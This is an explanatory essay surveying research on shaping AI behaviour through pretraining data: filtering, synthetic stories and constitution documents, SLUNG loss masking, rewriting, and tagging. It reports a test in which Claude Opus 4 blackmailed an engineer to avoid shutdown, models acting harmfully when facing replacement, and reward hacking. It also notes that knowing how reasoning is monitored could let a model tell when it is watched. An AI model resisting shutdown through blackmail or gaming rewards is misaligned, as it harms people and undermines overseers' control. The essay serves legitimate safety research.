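Supporters of filtering would remove stories about hostile machines and much of the writing on AI safety from pretraining data, and add stories in which AIs help and protect people. They argue that a model's picture of what AIs are like is hard to change later, and that altering the mix of training text adds little to the cost of pretraining.

Critics reply that a model trained without this text would be worse at some of the most important work people might give it, such as helping researchers study misalignment and advising policymakers and members of the public who want to understand the risks. Users could supply some of the missing material in the prompt, if they knew what was missing. A developer could also keep a second, unfiltered model for researchers. A full training run costs about $35,000 at the scale of these experiments, but a second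 run would be a serious expense for the largest models.

Another objection is that filtering could cause problems later in training. Models sometimes learn to earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. A model that has never read about reward hacking might try it less often. But if it found a hack anyway and training rewarded it, the model would have less context to understand what it had done, because the filter removed much of the text that explains which AI behaviour people object to and why. The model might then draw the wrong conclusion about what kind of AI it is and be less able to correct itself.

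The emergent misalignment experiment partly tests this objection, because it also trained models on bad behaviour in a narrow area. If the objection were right, the filtered model should have come out worse, but it didn't consistently do so. The test is rough because the experiment used bad advice rather than reward hacking, and ordinary text about doctors and money gives a model plenty of context for judging bad advice.

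Tice and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They think the small gains from adding filtering to good examples don't justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text. But they would consider withholding some details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use those details to work out when someone is watching. They suggest adding good examples, rewriting natural discussions of misalignment and filtering only the most harmful material.

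Much of the disagreement is therefore about how precise a filter can be. Technical details about monitoring are the kind of knowledge that filtering removes fairly durably, and a model can understand deception without them. A blocklist that drops every page mentioning "transformer" can't separate those details from the rest of the subject. A more precise classifier might, though many discussions of AI deception also explain how researchers detected it.

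### Stories for Claude

Anthropic has used a similar approach on its Claude models. In a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had mostly covered ordinary chat. They think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

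Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil for its models' misbehaviour, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The evidence for this is indirect. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, but that would probably help whatever the original cause was. Removing the science fiction from the training data would be a more direct test, and the filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest to that.

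Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. (Stories did less in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, where classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas.)

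Explaining the reasons for good behaviour mattered more than showing it. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas worked equally well.

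In a published sample of its reasoning, the model trained on those conversations lists blackmail as its first option, describes the threat it would make and the evidence it holds, then rejects the plan as manipulative. It plainly still understood what blackmail was. This is only one sample, and the scenario had already supplied the compromising emails, but it fits the pattern in the synthetic documents, which describe the alternative alongside the good behaviour.

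In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that a little explanatory text can change how a model generalizes from fine-tuning. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different documents explaining the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

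They used the same method to make models less likely to act harmfully when facing replacement. The documents explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why it is risky to reason that the end justifies the means. Training on these documents, combined with fine-tuning on example conversations, reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. These documents also describe the reasoning they argue against. The cheese experiment would be a better test of lost understanding, but Li and colleagues measured which values each copy adopted, not whether it could explain the other copy's values.

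### Compassion without an opponent

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic reports in which institutions find that concern for animal welfare leads to better results. The reports present this concern as part of competent work, with no instructions to care about animals and no arguments against other views. Their design doesn't require making the case that animals matter less. This makes them closer than the AI dilemmas to the kind of curation that raises the worry that models won't understand the views they were steered away from.

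On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on these documents scored 77%, and a model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. The comparison favours the first model, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens. In a separate experiment, training on animal welfare also made answers more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. Tests of power-seeking, acceptance of correction, resistance to harmful requests and general ability showed no significant change.

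None of these tests required the model to explain a farmer's or a hunter's view of animals. The closest measure is a score for setting out the trade-offs between different actions. The document-trained model scored slightly lower on this than the model trained on questions and answers. That could be weak evidence of one-sidedness, but the difference was small and the score concerns effects on animals.

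The effect also wore off quickly. The document-trained model's lead shrank to 6 points after 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction tuning and had practically disappeared after 5,000. But in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, much of the effect survived training on more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned. The amount of text may also matter, since their documents came to only about five million tokens.

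### How heavy the curation is, and what developers disclose

Light curation can change behaviour. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of training, less than a thousandth of the model's training data. Misaligned choices fell to about 1% before post-training and were at 15% after it. Such small additions leave the rest of the corpus in place, so they are unlikely to make a model ignorant of anything. Only the blocklist removed enough text to do that, and it improved behaviour much less. The fifth premise therefore looks weak for misaligned AI, because the curation that works best is unlikely to impair understanding.

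Whether this holds for commercial models depends on how they were trained, which their developers only partly disclose. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used their techniques, which shape a model's values with synthetic text, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This disclosure is unusually clear, but the paper reports amounts of text only for experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training data for the models people use is text of this kind.

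Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the same methods could instil bad values as easily as good ones. They call for audits of pretraining data, for developers to disclose when they use such methods, and for a range of people to have a say in which values to encode. To judge how the methods affect a model's understanding of the views it was steered away from, outsiders would also need to know whether the added documents include the arguments for those views.

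## Training methods that aim to keep understanding without imitation

Leaving a view out of the training text can reduce a model's understanding of it, but ordinary training on text that expresses the view teaches the model to write more such text. Several research groups have tried to avoid this tradeoff by changing which words the model learns to predict, rewriting the text, or labelling it.

### Reading a word without learning to say it

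In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, then uses that token as context for predicting later ones. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that separates these two steps, called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG). It keeps risky text in the training documents as context but doesn't reward the model for predicting it.

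Ordinary training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading everything before it. SLUNG starts with a classifier that labels each token as risky or not. Tokens that aren't risky keep the usual loss, −log pᵢ. For risky tokens there are two versions. The masked version sets the loss to 0. The penalised version, which the researchers call unlikelihood, sets it to

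−log(1 − pᵢ),

which grows as the model gets better at predicting the token.

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "He called them vermin, so she left", and the classifier marks only "vermin" as risky. With made-up probabilities, and ignoring punctuation, the losses are as follows.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
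| called | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| them | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| vermin | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.02 |
| so | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| she | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| left | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 16.81 | 12.90 | 12.92 |

Under ordinary training, "vermin" contributes more to the loss than any other word, so training pushes strongly to make it more probable. Masking removes that push. The penalty reverses it, since raising the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.5 would raise its loss from 0.02 to 0.69. But in all three versions the model has to predict "left", which is easier if it has inferred that "vermin" is an insult. She would have had less reason to leave if he had called them heroes.

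What the model learns about risky words therefore depends on what comes after them. It can learn a lot from a forum thread, because ordinary replies often follow the abuse. If a classifier marked every sentence of the polite pamphlet as risky, the masked version would learn almost nothing from it, unless the document included readers' responses.

### The toxicity experiment

Wang and colleagues tried SLUNG on Olmo-1B. They went back to a checkpoint near the end of its pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, the model's original corpus. A classifier sorted the sentences in these documents into harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and definitely toxic (34 million). In the masked version, the last two groups did not contribute to the loss. The penalty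 applied only to definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

They compared these two models with three others: the original Olmo-1B, a version that added only the harmless Reddit sentences, and a version trained in the ordinary way on all the Reddit text. To measure imitation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition, they fitted a linear probe to each model's last layer using 8,000 labelled comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

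The model trained in the ordinary way on toxic posts produced far more toxic text than any of the others. The original model produced the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Adding only harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic sentences rather than from familiarity with Reddit. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less of it, even after instruction tuning on 150,000 examples.

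So a model can learn to recognise abuse without learning to write it. It's less clear whether SLUNG models recognise abuse better than ordinary models do, because the probe used only the last layer. That layer mostly serves to predict the next word, and an ordinary model may represent toxicity more clearly in an earlier one.

The two versions had different side effects. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, on harmless Reddit posts the models hadn't seen. It was 17.14 for the masked model, 17.41 for the ordinarily trained model and 17.91 for the penalised one. The penalty apparently made the model worse at predicting harmless posts from the same places as the abuse. Penalising a political movement's slogans might also make a model worse at predicting what the movement's members say about unrelated topics such as car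 repair.

A second experiment tested knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-1B on short texts about fictional authors and marked only the authors' names as risky. The masked model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% for a model trained normally. It answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% for the normally trained model and 3.5% for one that had never seen the texts. The masked model therefore learned facts about the authors while rarely naming them, though it learned fewer than the normally trained model.

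### Masking as a way to remove knowledge

Rathi and Radford used loss masking for the opposite purpose, to remove medical knowledge from their models. The same technique can preserve understanding in one experiment and remove it in another because the experiments masked different things and measured different abilities.

| Experiment | Tokens without loss | What the model must still predict | What the researchers measured |
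|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Reddit posts | Toxic and possibly toxic sentences | Harmless sentences around them | Toxic output, and telling toxic comments from harmless ones |
| Fictional authors | The authors' names | The facts about each author | Use of names, and answers about the authors |
| Medicine | Medical words and phrases in the whole corpus | The non-medical parts of each page | Prediction of medical papers, exam answers and health advice |

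The results agree where the tests are similar, since the medical models could still recognise medical text, just as the SLUNG models could recognise toxic comments. The model in the author experiment still learned to predict nearly everything worth knowing, but most of the knowledge in the medical experiment was in the masked words.

The medical models failed multiple-choice exams, and a lower tendency to produce medical words can't explain that failure. The failure shows that models learn only a limited amount from text they read without being trained to predict. If a developer masked all of a movement's own writing, the model could probably recognize the movement's texts but would have learned few of the reasons for its views, unless other people's writing supplied them.

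Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested the effects of wrong tokens as words to predict and as context. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in ordinary text with wrong ones, which served in one role or both. Some replacements were random, and a language model chose others to fit the preceding words. Replacements chosen to fit did less damage than random ones as words to predict, but more as context.

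The researchers then tried to repair the damage from the fitting replacements, whose exact positions they knew. Masking the loss at those positions didn't help, and it made one of the two models slightly worse. Marking the same positions as unreliable in the model's input repaired about 40% of the damage. So a model still learns from a masked token through its effect on later predictions. SLUNG depends on this, but it is a problem for anyone using masking to remove a subject or protect private data. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which applies the method to private data, warns that for this reason it gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

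### Rewriting harmful pages as lessons

Recontextualisation lets the model learn to predict every word of its training text, but changes that text first. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used it in *Safety Pretraining* to produce over 100 billion tokens of text.

The researchers first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 for middle-school students, in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The model also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the markers made up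 5% of its length.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same kind of safety post-training, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning, and the models' average score on nine general benchmarks.

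| Pretraining text | Successful attacks | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Also rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Also moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Also markers in unsafe text | about 8% | – |

The model trained only on the safest pages was the easiest to attack. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. Attack success measures whether a model complies, which is a poor guide to what it understands, so this result is only weak evidence for the worry about curation. The rewritten pages taught a cautious, explanatory style, which could by itself have made the model trained on them safer. Adding the same amount of rewritten harmless text would have been a useful control.

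For recognition there is only the slight improvement that Sam and colleagues found in their later study of similar material.

### What the rewriting leaves out

Maini and colleagues give an example of a rewritten web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page describes the three victims and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the published part of the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, connected to racism and a lack of understanding and respect.

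The rewriting removed the date, the place and the number of victims, but the greater loss is the fact that people bought and kept these pictures as souvenirs. That suggests many saw nothing shameful in the killings, and from it a model can learn something about how the people involved saw themselves. Few of them would have accepted "a lack of understanding", which is a critic's explanation. The original page was a short factual description by an outsider, not an adherent, and the rewriting made even that less informative.

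The rewriting instructions make this kind of loss likely. They require the rewriting model to keep all the core ideas, but also to remove or rephrase anything that resembles propaganda and to make each sentence safe when read alone. Someone arguing for a harmful view states premises in their own voice and builds towards a conclusion. If each sentence must be safe on its own, a rewrite can report that conclusion but can hardly present several sentences of the argument without interrupting it. A model trained on the rewrites would learn that the view exists and why it is wrong, but not much about why it appeals to people.

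The scoring rules determine how much of a view remains in the training data. Even a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs can give a page a score of 2, which is enough for a rewrite. Pages with extremist beliefs or conspiracy theories score 4 and become refusals. The polite pamphlet could score 3, in which case its claims would reappear in something like a school lesson. If it scored 4, the model would instead see an assistant decline a request for help with the pamphlet, and most of the pamphlet's reasoning would probably disappear.

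Critics can explain a view more fully than this, so the experiment is only weak evidence for or against the second premise, that text by critics and reporters can't replace text by adherents. A better test would compare rewrites for schoolchildren with rewrites required to state the view in a form its holders would accept.

### Labelling instead of rewriting

Tagging keeps the original text and trains the model on it with the ordinary loss. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called conditional training. A classifier scores each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" marker before sentences that score well and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict both the markers and the text. When people use the model, the developer starts every output with the good marker.

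Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using the markers from the start of pretraining worked better than adding them during fine-tuning. Of the methods they tried, which included filtering and a penalty like SLUNG's, conditional training gave the best balance between low toxicity and staying close to the output of GPT-3, a much larger model. They tested general language skills but not whether the models could recognise toxicity.

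Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did test recognition in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They put plain-language labels, such as a sentence calling a post toxic, before 90% of the passages that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, and labelled most of the very clean passages as non-toxic. Their models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The labels reduced the chance of toxic output by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering, but most of the 61% reduction appeared only when the prompt also asked for non-toxic text.

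With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the labelled models scored 1.3% higher than ordinary ones on four tests of recognising offensive or biased posts. The gain is small, but labelling did not worsen recognition. Developers have also used tags in large models. Rathi and Radford cite Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, among earlier work that added control tokens for toxicity or used human feedback in pretraining.

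### Knowing what to refuse

More recent work keeps dangerous knowledge in a model but uses a marker to control when the model shares it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continued the pretraining of existing models on papers about dangerous biology, putting a marker before the most hazardous sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse the same questions when it was absent. Only the developer can insert the marker, so ordinary users get the refusal.

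After a 14-billion-parameter model learned both the dangerous answers and the refusals, its accuracy on the weapons biology exam fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its score on general and biological knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals alone lowered the exam score further, to 1.9%, but also lowered the general knowledge score to 47.9%. The refusal-only model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model that learned both.

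Lee and colleagues also varied what the model knew by training 24 models with between 30% and 100% of the answers given with the marker correct. Models that retained more dangerous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions while answering harmless ones (rank correlation 0.54). The wrong answers could have disrupted training in other ways, but this is still some of the more direct evidence that a model needs to know a subject to draw fine distinctions within it.

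Rathi and Radford's model, trained without medical words, did well at refusing health questions, but that task only required detecting unfamiliar words. Lee and colleagues' models had to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology, which uses much of the same vocabulary. Moderating political speech is more like the virology task, since a call for expulsion and a call for stricter border checks share most of their words.

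Markers don't always confine a behavior to the prompts that contain them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a "quarantine" mode in which AIs may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on reckless medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the quarantine marker in the prompt. Without the marker, the model still gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. The model trained on the documents also kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

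However, prompts that merely resembled the quarantine prompts brought some of the bad behaviour back, and the results didn't hold reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family. A plain instruction to give harmful advice, used during fine-tuning and then dropped, worked at least as well. If a developer used a marker to confine extremist writing, an analyst's ordinary question about extremism might also cause the model to produce it.

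### Separating discussion from promotion

All these methods need a classifier, and most classifiers rate how harmful a text is without distinguishing text that promotes the harm from text that discusses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* divides text into three classes for each of five kinds of harm. Safe text is unrelated to the harm, topical text discusses it, as in an article about why some people believe the Earth is flat, and toxic text promotes it. A developer could then remove only the toxic text and keep the reporting, history and criticism.

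A filter that removes only pages promoting harmful views would leave a lot of text that discusses them. In FineWeb, a large web corpus, 10.6% of pages discussed harmful subjects without promoting them, and 3.9% were toxic. For hate and violence, the figures were 3.5% and 0.3%. For ideological harm, which includes conspiracy theories and radicalisation, they were 2.1% and 0.6%. However, a page reporting on a view may contain little about what its adherents think.

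HarmFormer, the classifier trained on these classes, works best on sexual content, which matters least for this question. Its F1 score for toxic pages is 0.91 for sexual content, but only 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence. It finds 44% of the pages that promote hate or violence, so more than half would stay in the corpus. Most of its false alarms are pages that only report an incident or a hateful statement, the kind of page the topical class is meant to protect. Its training labels were also unreliable for ideological harm and for hate and violence. They came from GPT-4o, which scored only 0.67 in each of these two categories when the researchers compared it with human experts.

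A developer using this filter would lose some good reporting and keep much propaganda. That might do little damage to the model's understanding, but only because the filter had partly failed. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, leaving that for future work. A model trained on text from a more accurate filter would directly test the second premise, because it would know harmful views almost entirely through other people's accounts.

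### How the methods compare

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to produce | Abilities tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUNG, masked | Original text | Everything except risky tokens | Recognition of toxicity; knowledge of facts about fictional authors | Learns little from a document that is risky throughout |
| SLUNG, penalised | Original text | Everything else, while avoiding risky tokens | The same | Worse at predicting harmless text from the same sources |
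| Recontextualisation | Rewritten lessons and refusals | Explanations and criticism | Recognition, slightly improved in a later study | Drops adherents' reasons and voice |
| Conditional training | Original text with good or bad markers | Both kinds, each after its marker | None of the four | The model can still write the bad text |
| Toxicity labels | Original text, much of it labelled | Both kinds of text | Recognition, slightly improved | Works well only with an instruction in the prompt |
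| Marker with refusals | Original text with hazardous sentences marked | Refusals, or dangerous answers after the marker | Knowledge of facts, and telling dangerous questions from harmless ones | Anyone with the model's weights could use the marker |
| Filtering only toxic pages | Safe and topical text | Safe and topical text | None, since nobody trained a model on it | Confuses reporting with promotion |

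Several of these studies measured recognition, but none asked a model to explain an opponent's reasons, answer as an adherent or judge how persuasive a text would be. For recognition, SLUNG suggests that developers can largely avoid choosing between removing a view and having the model reproduce it.

Simulation is harder to separate from imitation. A language model predicts what an extremist will say by assigning probabilities to the next words, and it writes as an extremist by sampling from those same probabilities. Wang and colleagues want their model to assign low probability to risky passages, so by design it should score poorly on a test that measures the probability it gives to an adherent's real reply. Conditional training and the marker method keep the ability to simulate but restrict who can use it. A company could give its moderators access to the marked mode and keep it from the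 public, as long as users can't bypass the restriction and nobody else gets the weights.

Some users may not need the adherent's own words. If a moderator wants to know how the pamphlet's author will respond to a correction, a plain prediction that he will accuse the statistics office of lying could be enough. That prediction contains nothing toxic, so neither masking nor a penalty would discourage a model from making it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can learn to make such predictions from text it was given as input but never trained to produce.
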